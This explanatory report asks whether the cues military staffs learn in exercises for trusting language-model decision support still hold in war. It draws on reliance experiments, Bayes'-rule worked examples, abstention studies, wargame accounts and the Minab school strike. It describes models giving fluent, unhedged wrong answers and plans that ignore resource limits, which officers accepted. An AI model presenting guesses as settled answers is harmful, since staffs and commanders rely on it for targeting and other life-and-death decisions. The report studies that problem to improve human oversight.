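# Does trust in language models learned in military exercises survive wartime surprise and enemy deception?

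## What do staffs learn about a language model in exercises?

A military staff is the group of officers who help a commander understand a situation and decide what to do. They collect reports, estimate where the enemy is and what it will do next, track fuel and ammunition, and write plans. Armed forces now give parts of this work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text and reply to written requests in fluent prose. A model can summarize several hundred overnight reports in a page, assess whether an enemy attack looks likely, and draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a commander compares before choosing one.

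All of this is decision support, software that summarises, assesses or recommends while a person keeps the decision. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, suggest starting with the running estimate, each staff section's constantly updated judgement about its own field. They also describe Agent Network, a US system launched in June 2026, which scans intelligence continuously and turns what it finds into options within seconds. Similar software is already used in combat. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven, its main platform for AI-assisted targeting, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, such platforms combine "a variety of AI tools". A language model may therefore be only one part of them.

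Staffs can't check every answer a model gives, because checking would take up the time the model saved. Officers instead rely on signs that an answer is right or wrong, and they can learn those signs in exercises, where mistakes do less harm. We don't yet know whether what they learn still works in a war, against an enemy who surprises and deceives them, because no published experiment has followed soldiers from an exercise into combat to measure this. The evidence is indirect and comes from tests of models, laboratory studies of people taking advice from AI, accounts of exercises and of combat, and training research from other fields.

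### One example and the terms it needs

Take an intelligence section in a division headquarters that asks its model the same question every morning of a long exercise: has the enemy's reserve tank brigade left its assembly area? The model answers yes or no, attaches a percentage for its confidence, and lists the reports behind the answer. The section asks forty times. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

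Twenty of the answers cite two or more independent reports, and eighteen of those are right. The other twenty cite a single report, and ten of those are right. An officer who notices this pattern has found a reliance cue, which is a sign in a model's answer or its setting that a user takes as evidence that the answer is right or wrong. Cue validity is how well a cue separates right answers from wrong ones in a given setting. It is fairly high here, since 90% of the answers citing two or more reports are right, compared with 50% of those citing one.

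Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a brigade has left, the section over-relies on the model when it passes on to the commander a wrong answer that the brigade is still there, and under-relies when it rejects a correct answer that the brigade has gone. Even a good cue leaves some of both errors. An officer who accepts every answer with two reports behind it and rejects the rest will accept two wrong answers and reject ten right ones. An officer who accepted everything would handle the same number of mornings correctly, 28 of the 40, but would accept twelve wrong answers instead of two. The cue changes the mix of mistakes, and this helps if missing a tank brigade does more harm than a false alarm.

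The model's stated confidence, given as a percentage, is another possible cue. The model is calibrated if this confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, if it attaches 80% to fifteen answers and twelve of them are right, it is calibrated at that level, but the officer still doesn't know which three are wrong.

Suppose the brigade in the exercise always moved by road, with its radios on and drones overhead. In the war that follows, the radios are silent and the drones can't fly. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and the cases it is now used on. An out-of-distribution case, or unfamiliar case, is a single case unlike those the model was built or tested on, such as the one morning when the brigade leaves by rail, hidden in civilian freight wagons. CSET's guidance on decision support warns commanders that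 AI systems are prone to fail when the setting differs meaningfully from their training data. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports early findings that hint at the same problem, since models tailored to mountain warfare gave more relevant recommendations than general-purpose ones.

The staff, too, has learned from a sample, since its rule about two reports rests on forty mornings with one scripted enemy. A rail move might be well covered in the large body of military history a model was trained on but new to the officers reading its answer, or the reverse.

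### How an exercise differs from war

Military exercises follow a script. Canavan (2024), in *Delivering Realistic and Credible Exercise Content*, explains how NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway prepares one for large headquarters exercises. Over three workshops, writers, including trusted agents from the units in training, script events (major occurrences), the incidents that make them up, and the injections that bring those incidents to the players' attention. They then synchronise the script with the scenario, the trained unit's own orders and the actions of the opposing force, who play the enemy. Canavan calls the result an "artificial exercise environment". A control group keeps the exercise on course during play. Fulton (2025), in *Precision in Planning*, describes one such group at the US-led exercise Avenger Triad 25, whose job included seeing that "scenarios stay on track".

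When a staff learns to interpret a language model's output in an exercise, most of the reports the model receives were written by someone who wanted the staff to be able to use them. In a war, no one prepares reports to suit the staff in this way, and the enemy may write some to mislead it.

The enemy in an exercise also plays by rules. A 2016 commentary, The Strategy Bridge's *Train Like You Fight and the Command Post Exercise*, likens the average headquarters exercise to infantry training against a plastic target on a timer, with "no guileful reaction" to what the unit does. The commentary is a polemic, and Canavan's centre lists among its goals a script that adjusts during play to challenge the trained unit's plan. But in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, played the enemy and battered a navy task force with irregular units. The Navy then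 changed the rules in the trained side's favour, according to The Diplomat's *How Not to Prepare for War* (2014). An enemy played by AI can also be too orderly. In an Arctic crisis game, an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The evaluators in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* judged its pressure coherent and realistic but found it weak at the volatile, personality-driven decisions they expect of Russia in a crisis.

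Exercises also give staffs outcome feedback, which is later knowledge of whether a given answer was right. Umpires know where the tank brigade is, and afterwards they can compare its true position with the staff's estimate. Without this feedback, the officer in the example could not have counted eighteen out of twenty.

Some recent exercises have used a language model to generate the facts of the scenario, which makes those facts a less reliable standard for checking answers. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, a model played the corps headquarters above a division staff of 61 students. It generated the enemy updates and battle damage assessments, supervised by a control cell of one medical service officer with little targeting experience. In *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the instructor Thad Weist mostly approves of the arrangement, but warns that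 such output can be plausible and wrong, and that officers under time pressure may accept it uncritically.

The same college went further on 12 November 2025, when 32 officers played nine turns of a Pacific war in under three hours with a model as umpire. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by instructors and students, reports that officers checked each ruling in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. They used tables of missile hit probabilities to correct loss estimates that looked too optimistic, and they raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos. This gave them real practice in catching errors, but the prompt templates also made the model print labels such as "confidence: High (75–100%)". The game could not show whether rulings with that label were right at least three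 times in four, because the rulings themselves determined what happened in the game. Officers therefore had little reason either to trust the label or to distrust it.

### Which cues people use

The most detailed evidence on what leads people to rely on a language model comes from an online experiment with civilians. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those cases. When participants explained their trust, they talked about the model's explanations, its sources, and whether it contradicted itself.

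They then tested those features on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictitious model whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Each person saw each of the eight combinations once and never learned whether an answer was correct. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

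| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row shows more agreement with wrong answers than with right ones. This is because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer was often the one that sounded right. Down each column, an explanation raised agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations therefore made people much more likely to accept an answer, but were a poor guide to whether it was true. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about six points and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten.

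The sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Participants who did open a link got more questions right when Theta was wrong (37.0% against 24.2%), but they chose to click, so they may already have been more careful. The links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, but a citation to a bad report would look much the same to anyone who didn't open it.

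People were only somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one case, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Agreement with wrong answers was 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was contradictory. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and because only three questions involved them, the size of the drop is uncertain.

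None of these people were officers, and trivia about body parts and mammals is very different from an enemy order of battle. The participants also got no feedback, so the experiment can't show how people learn a cue. It does show the habits people bring to a model before any exercise begins. They rely on explanations, find citations reassuring, and rarely check.

### What users took away from recent exercises

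Good performance builds trust quickly. In September 2025 the US Air Force brought American, Canadian and British operators together with seven software teams in Las Vegas for DASH 3, a two-week trial of AI planning tools. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of them were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people produced in about 19 minutes. Operators who arrived sceptical grew more trusting during the trial, and the organisers observed no hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. However, staff entered the effects of weather by hand, and Richards and Arrington add that the vendor of the 97% tool had cleaned up the data and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem. The operators learned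 that the tool plans well from prepared inputs, but they did not see how it plans from unprepared ones.

In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) used surveys and usage rates to follow a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College over a school year. The students had a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–2025. They used it most in mission analysis, the early step in which a planning team works out what the problem is. Use fell later, but those who kept using it rated its answers more highly. Students also used it more outside their own field. One Army artillery officer was much keener to consult the model when playing a logistics or information planner than when working on artillery. In the final exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they often found its output redundant.

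The students had a sensible reason for this, since they knew that models make things up and expected basic knowledge to be safer than expert knowledge. But it also made the answers harder for them to check. An artillery officer can test an answer about artillery against experience, but has to judge one about fuel supply mainly by how it reads, and the civilians in Kim and colleagues' experiment did badly when they had to judge answers that way. The college never measured success by the quality of the plans, so we can learn from its experience when officers turn to a model, but almost nothing about how often it misled them.

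NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tested the model itself more directly in its wargame Frontlines of Rasputitsa, which ran in three phases on 28 November 2025. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) summarises the results without giving error rates. When AI played the whole game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When people played alongside it, it taught the rules well but carried them out inaccurately. Compliance improved significantly when the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format. A player would learn that a convincing narrative is weak evidence of correct procedure, and that lesson should also apply in wartime. Structured rules may help less there, because an enemy's intentions don't follow a rulebook that designers can tidy up and players can check against.

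*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two events at the US Army War College in July 2025 that most clearly show people being misled by a language model. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team saw the flaw about thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

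The other event, on 1 July, was a crisis exercise about a Chinese cyberattack. The students' policy papers left out Taiwan, and Donovan never brought it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models, by design, cannot reason their way to something unprecedented. One omission can't support so broad a conclusion, particularly when neither the scenario nor the papers mentioned Taiwan and the model dates from 2024. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

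How the two errors were found matters more here than what they prove about the model. The resource problem emerged because the team had to work with its plan for half an hour during the game. An experienced facilitator who was not working on the problem noticed the missing island because they knew what a good answer should contain. A wartime staff may have neither that half hour nor such a facilitator, but its officers will still have the habits they formed when they had both. Which lessons from exercises depend on conditions that war removes?

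## Why can a cue that held in exercises mislead in war?

A rule such as "trust answers with two reports behind them" can accurately summarise what happened in one exercise and still fail in a war. It can fail in more than one way, and each calls for a different response, so a staff that mistakes one for another can end up checking the wrong answers. Bayes' rule, a result in probability, is enough to tell these failures apart.

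### Bayes' rule and the unhedged answer

Take the same intelligence section, but give it a different reliance cue. Sometimes the model hedges, with phrases such as "probably" or "on limited reporting", and sometimes it answers flatly. The officers want to know how far they can trust a flat, unhedged answer. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Over a series of exercises, the model gives 1,000 answers, and the umpires find 100 of them (10%) wrong. The model hedges 70% of its wrong answers (70 of 100) but only 10% of its right ones (90 of 900). Of the 840 unhedged answers, 30 are wrong, or 3.6%. Of the 160 hedged answers, 70 are wrong, or 44%.

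Bayes' rule is this count written as a formula, where P(A | B) means the probability of A when B is true:

P(wrong | unhedged) = P(unhedged | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(unhedged)

The model left 30% of its wrong answers unhedged. Since 10% of all answers were wrong and 84% were unhedged, about 3.6% of the unhedged answers were wrong (0.30 × 0.10 ÷ 0.84 = 0.036). An officer needs to know this last figure, because the 30% only describes how the model behaves when it is wrong.

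Before anyone looks at the wording, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. Flat wording is a third as common among wrong answers (30%) as among right ones (90%), so it divides those odds by three, to 1 to 27, which is again 3.6%. The result depends on how often the model errs and how strongly the wording separates its errors from its correct answers. Officers learn only the combined result, that flat answers are nearly always right, and war can change either factor without their seeing it.

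### Three ways the rule can fail

Suppose that in the war 30% of answers are wrong, but the model hedges right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 of the 300 wrong ones are unhedged, as are 630 of the 700 right ones. An unhedged answer is now wrong 90 times in 720, or 12.5%. The cue is still useful, since hedged answers are wrong 75% of the time and officers do well to check those first. But they would be mistaken to treat unhedged answers as being as safe as they used to be.

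Now suppose the error rate is 30% and the model hedges only 10% of its wrong answers, the same share as its right ones. This might happen if it wrote about unfamiliar situations as fluently as familiar ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 270 of the 300 wrong ones would be unhedged, along with 630 of the 700 right ones. Unhedged answers would then be wrong 30% of the time (270 of 900), and so would hedged ones (30 of 100), so users could no longer use hedging to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

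The cue can also reverse, so that officers should trust hedged answers more than unhedged ones. True reports in this war are late, garbled and contradictory, so the model hedges 40% of its 700 right answers. False reports are clear and consistent because the enemy wrote them to be believed, and the model hedges only 10% of the 300 wrong answers it bases on them. That leaves 420 right and 270 wrong answers unhedged, so 39% of unhedged answers are wrong, compared with about 10% of hedged ones (30 of 310).

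| Invented setting | All answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that are hedged | Right answers that are hedged | Unhedged answers that are wrong | Hedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 10% | 70% | 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| War: more errors, same cue | 30% | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |
| War: cue stops separating | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| War: cue reverses | 30% | 10% | 40% | 39% | 10% |

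In the last two rows, the cue changes and errors also rise. If errors had stayed at 10%, a flat answer would be wrong 10% of the time with the useless cue and 14% of the time with the reversed one. Much of the danger comes from both changes happening together, which seems likely enough because bad information could plausibly cause both.

Changes in the error rate or the cue also affect the staff's workload. Suppose the staff section checks every hedged answer, catches any error in it, and passes the flat answers straight to the commander. In the exercises it checked 160 of 1,000 answers and let 30 errors through. If the model makes more errors but the cue works as before, the section checks 280 answers and lets 90 errors through. With the useless cue, it checks only 100 and lets 270 through. With the reversed cue, it also lets 270 through but checks 310 answers, nearly twice as many as in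 the exercises. Checking 310 answers at random would have caught about 93 errors instead of 30.

Officers can count how often the model hedges without knowing the right answers, but they can't tell from that count alone which of these changes has happened. The model hedged 16% of the time in the exercises. That share rises to 28% if errors grow and the cue holds, and to 31% if the cue reverses. These two figures are close, but the staff should keep its rule in the first case and reverse it in the second. If the cue stops working, hedging falls to 10%, so the model sounds surer than it did in the exercises while making three times as many mistakes. To tell these cases apart, officers need feedback on outcomes, which arrives slowly and incompletely in war.

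### A cue's validity belongs to its setting

The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked on the same problem in human vision. Nobody sees distance directly, so people infer it from signs such as how high an object stands in the field of view. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, distinguished a cue's validity, which he called "ecological validity", from its utilisation, the weight a person gives it. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe how researchers measure the two separately. In a 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The researcher could compute each score's correlation with the patients' tested IQs, which measures validity, and with each psychologist's estimates, which measures utilisation. A correlation of 1 is a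 perfect match, 0 is no relation, and a negative value means that one rises as the other falls. The median psychologist's estimates correlated 0.47 with the patients' tested IQs.

Brunswik also reports preliminary work by a doctoral student, Stanford Seidner, on magazine photographs. An object's height in the picture correlated about 0.6 with its real distance, and its brightness about 0.2. Height works as a cue because most things in photographs stand on the ground, so the farther ones appear higher. For ceiling lamps, or aircraft flying level overhead, the farther ones appear lower, and a viewer with the same eyes and habits would be misled.

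In Brunswik's terms, the validity of hedging as a cue is its correlation with error. That correlation is 0.49 in the exercises, zero when the cue stops separating right answers from wrong ones, and −0.30 when the cue reverses. When errors rise and the cue is unchanged, the correlation rises to 0.61. By this measure the cue has improved, although unhedged answers are wrong three and a half times as often as before. A staff could therefore measure a cue's validity correctly and still trust the model too much if it didn't also track how often the model was wrong overall.

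An officer who moves from an exercise to a war may keep the same cue utilisation, but the cue's validity was established only in the exercise. Brunswik thought that psychologists overlooked this kind of gap because they sampled people carefully and situations carelessly. One study he criticised had 274 judges estimate the intelligence of 12 children. He suspected that sampling situations well might matter more than sampling people well, since people resemble one another more than situations do. In his own survey of how well people judge size, an observer repeatedly stopped one student during her daily routine and had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and he analysed 93 of those moments. Military exercises are closer to the study with 12 children. Several hundred officers may work with a model in one scenario, against one scripted enemy, and agree about which of its answers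 to trust. Their agreement shows that officers resemble one another, but it is weak evidence that the same answers would deserve trust in a different war.

### What experience needs before it deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders and other experts make good decisions fast. They expected to disagree about when to trust experienced judgement, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting it. The environment must have stable links between cues and later events, and people must have an adequate chance to learn those links through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses who sense that a newborn is developing an infection meet both conditions, but stock pickers don't, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already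 reflect it.

A long enough exercise meets the feedback condition fairly well because it has umpires, but war usually does not meet it. If no attack comes, the section may never find out whether the tank brigade stayed put or moved and then received new orders.

Regularity is harder to judge. Kahneman and Klein class war with poker, as an uncertain activity in which the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success. But the regularities that make a tactical move good, such as a tank's need for fuel, are different from the link between a language model's wording and the truth of its answer. Tanks will still need fuel in the next war, whereas the wording might track the truth in exercises only because the scriptwriters' reports were clean. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of professions that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among experienced intelligence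 analysts, so military work can't be classed as a whole as regular or irregular.

Even when people get good feedback, they don't always use it. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, rather than how good it is. Several thin reports that repeat one another can therefore make officers more confident than they should be.

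The two conditions help decide whether experience has produced a skill, but not whether the skill applies somewhere else. An exercise that met both could produce officers who are good at judging the model in exercises but not in war. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. They call a learning environment "kind" if the two match closely and "wicked" if they differ systematically. One such difference arises when the learning setting leaves out some cases. For example, a personnel manager who hires only high scorers on a test never finds out how low scorers would have done. In the same way, a scenario in which the enemy always has its radios on leaves out the silent brigade. More practice with the same script may not help, because it leaves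 out the same cases, and it may just make officers more certain.

In another kind of wicked environment, the learner's own actions produce the feedback. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid before symptoms appeared. The predictions kept coming true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease. The Command and General Staff College wargame that used a model as umpire had a milder form of this problem.

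People tend to assume that the two settings match. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the assumption takes little effort and partly because it is unclear what to replace it with. An officer who knows that the exercises never included a silent brigade has reason to doubt the 3.6%, but can't get a better number from that knowledge alone.

### A measured relation that did not always carry over

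The argument so far rests on arithmetic and general theories of judgement. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) comes closer to a direct test, using civilian forecasts. The paper is about when a person can be sure of gaining from a model's forecasts. If the person knows exactly how those forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them helps. If that relation is uncertain, a guaranteed gain requires much more. The gain is guaranteed when the model's errors tend to run opposite to the person's. If the errors overlap, the overlap must be smaller than the model's weakest plausible link with the truth, multiplied by the share of variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. A staff that has measured its model in an exercise knows the relation there, but is in the uncertain case once war breaks out.

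Human and model errors overlapped in both datasets. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96. Part of this correlation arises because two forecasters who both stay near 50% on a yes-or-no event will always miss in the same direction. On a set of 43 survey experiments, where people and a model predicted the size of an effect, the correlation was 0.22. These results suggest that agreement between an officer and a model, a tempting cue for relying on the model, is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent observers.

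Byun and Wilder's test of transfer bears most directly on exercises. They worked out the best weights for combining human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then used those weights on the remaining topic and compared them with fresh weights fitted on half of that topic's own data. The transferred weights sometimes did badly. Their average squared error was about six times that of the fresh weights for survey experiments on immigration attitudes, and nearly seven times for those on race and ethnicity. On other topics they did about as well as the fresh weights, and on one group of ForecastBench questions, about prices, they had roughly half the error, perhaps because they drew on more data. Experience from elsewhere can therefore be more useful than a little new experience on the spot, which is a reason not to discard everything learned in exercises as soon as a war begins.

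Byun and Wilder also looked for a warning sign by measuring how closely human and model forecasts moved together on each topic, which does not require knowing the outcomes. Large changes in that measure did not reliably coincide with the borrowed weights failing. The price questions showed the largest change, yet the borrowed weights did well on them. A staff that disagrees with its model more than usual therefore cannot conclude from this alone that its old rules have stopped working.

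The study involved no soldiers, enemy or hedged wording, and a formula set the weights rather than a person reading answers. Its 43 experiments were spread over ten topics, so the results for any one topic are also shaky. The study is good evidence that a measured relation between people and a model can fail to carry over, and that the failures are hard to predict, but it doesn't show how large they would be in war.

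### Cues that rest on logic

A good objection is that some cues don't depend on the scenario. If an answer contains the claims that the whole brigade left at dawn and that none of its battalions has moved, at least one of them is false, whether in an exercise or in a war. Under Bayes' rule, a response in which everything is true has zero probability of contradicting itself, so a contradiction means there is an error, however common errors are and however the setting has changed.

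A response that contradicts itself contains at least one false statement, however much conditions change between exercise and war. But the contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, and the model's main conclusion may still be true. Nor does consistency show that a response is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of responses in an exercise contain an error and 40% of those contradict themselves. A consistent response then contains an error about 6% of the time. If 30% of responses in the war contain an error and only 5% of those contradict themselves, a consistent response contains one about 29% of the time. An officer can therefore still treat a contradiction as a sign of error in war, but how far to trust a consistent answer depends on rates that may have changed since the exercise.

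Contradictions between reports need separate treatment. If one patrol places the brigade in a wood and another at a railhead at the same hour, at least one report is wrong, but a model that passes on both has described the evidence correctly. Officers who mark such an answer down as inconsistent will reject good answers when true reporting is messy, as in the example where the cue reverses.

Many useful checks rely on both logic and facts about the setting. A staff can always compare the fuel a plan needs with the fuel in stock, and this kind of check would have exposed the flawed plan in the Army War College game before play began. The subtraction will be right in any war, but the stock figure may be two days old. An officer can open a cited report and see whether it supports the model's claim, but not whether the report is true. Even the rule about two independent reports rests partly on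 logic, since independent observers seldom make the same mistake. But the staff must still establish that the reports are independent, and reports from two patrols that watched the same decoy don't qualify.

People can also fail to use a cue that is still valid. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although quickly adding the two prices would show them a total of $1.20. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Similarly, participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment usually accepted the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation.

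## How do a language model's errors change when conditions are unfamiliar or information is poor?

A staff's language model can do worse in war than in exercises even without enemy deception. The situation may be unfamiliar, or the model may receive degraded information, meaning reports that are unintentionally missing, late, stale, garbled or contradictory. Either problem can raise the error rate, weaken the cues that officers use to spot errors, or do both. Researchers have measured these effects, but mostly in small models answering civilian quiz questions, so much of what follows about headquarters is inference.

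### New tactics and new equipment

A model trained on old text can still succeed at something new. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The model had no existing solution to copy, and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. This contradicts the view that such a model must fail when something new happens, which is roughly what Wilcox and Metcalf had concluded from the exercise in which Donovan never brought up Taiwan.

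However, a mathematical problem includes all the information needed to solve it, and anyone with the training can check a proposed answer. In some military surprises, the reports also contain enough information to work out what is happening. If there are reports of empty roads, silent radios and an unusual number of freight wagons, a strong model may well infer that the tank brigade is leaving by rail, even if no brigade has ever left that way before. But the model cannot work out the range of a jammer that the enemy first switched on last week without a report on it.

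When a report lacks information, a model will probably fill the gap with what is usual. Suppose the enemy has a new bridging vehicle that gets a brigade across a river in twenty minutes, while the old one took two hours. A model asked when the brigade could be across will probably work from two hours unless someone has given it the new figure. Its answer would look like a good answer from an exercise, with sound arithmetic and a genuine source for the crossing time, but the source would describe the old vehicle. This is an inference from how the models are trained, and a model that can search current intelligence may avoid the mistake.

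*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests something narrower, whether models still answer correctly when a question changes slightly. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from questions that some model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, those five averaged 86%.

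During an exercise, a staff mostly sees how well the model does on a single try, because officers seldom rephrase a question and ask it again. The gap between single-try and repeated-try performance would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, since Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This suggests more caution when a model reads a map or a drone photograph than when it reads a typed report.

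Older figures also suggest that image recognition becomes less accurate in poor conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. That was image-recognition software rather than a language model, and it may have improved since. But a language model that summarises such detections receives each one as a line of text, which gives no sign that the picture was blurred unless a confidence figure comes with it.

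### Missing reports

Suppose low cloud grounds the drones, a patrol misses its radio call, and there is no other evidence of whether the brigade has left its assembly area. The model should answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which researchers call "abstention". It is likely to report instead that the brigade is still there, because it was there every other morning. To the officer, this would look like any other morning's answer, though it might have one fewer citation.

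The closest measurements concern facts missing from a model's memory. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on obscure facts. With no instructions about uncertainty, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. Under the same conditions, Gemini answered 99.9%, and 44% of its answers were wrong.

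Zong and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Whenever a model abstained, they then made it guess, to see whether it had been right to abstain. They also tried a longer prompt, in which they asked for a confidence figure, listed some principles of honest speech and set out a scoring system: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". The table converts their rates for GPT-5 mini into answers per 1,000 questions.

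| Instruction to GPT-5 mini | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about uncertainty | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| Confidence, principles and points | 364 | 200 | 436 |

The simple instruction removed most of the wrong answers, but GPT-5 mini also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same instruction, Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered 0.2%. A staff that has learned how to interpret "I don't know" from one model can't assume the same interpretation holds for another, or perhaps even for the next version of the same model.

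A commander might prefer to set a confidence threshold, such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether 12 versions of small open models follow such a rule. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but it lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. The explicit option to abstain changed the models' behavior, while the threshold had little effect, even when the prompt stated how likely their answer was to be right.

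The most capable models available do somewhat better. Moon summarises an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues in which four of these models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

A model may detect a gap in a file of reports more easily than a gap in its memory, because it can compare the time of the latest report with the current time. But the gap in the file may also be harder to detect, because the model can answer from yesterday's reports. We can't tell from these tests which effect is stronger, but they do show that a model's willingness to answer is poor evidence that it has the information it needs.

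### Stale data

When a model treats old facts as current, its answer can pass nearly every check that officers learn in exercises. The sources are real and support the claim. Two independent reports from Monday agree because both were true then. The model probably won't hedge, and asking it again won't help if it reads the same records each time. The only visible sign may be a date, which can mislead if it shows when someone last edited the file instead of when someone last looked at the place. How often language models make this mistake in a headquarters is unknown.

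Stale data may have contributed to a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. Satellite images from 2013 show the school sharing a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Just Security, citing news reports, says the core finding of a preliminary US inquiry was that outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency led to a targeting error.

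凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a US media report of 19 September, says that American analysts spotted the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database. The summary also says that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds cuts in the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

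Some people at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent entries in the basic intelligence on potential targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If the report is right, these officers took the absence of a warning as a reason to trust the data, which is justified only if the software checks for such flaws. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind can flag how recent their data is, which would make this a preventable failure of configuration.

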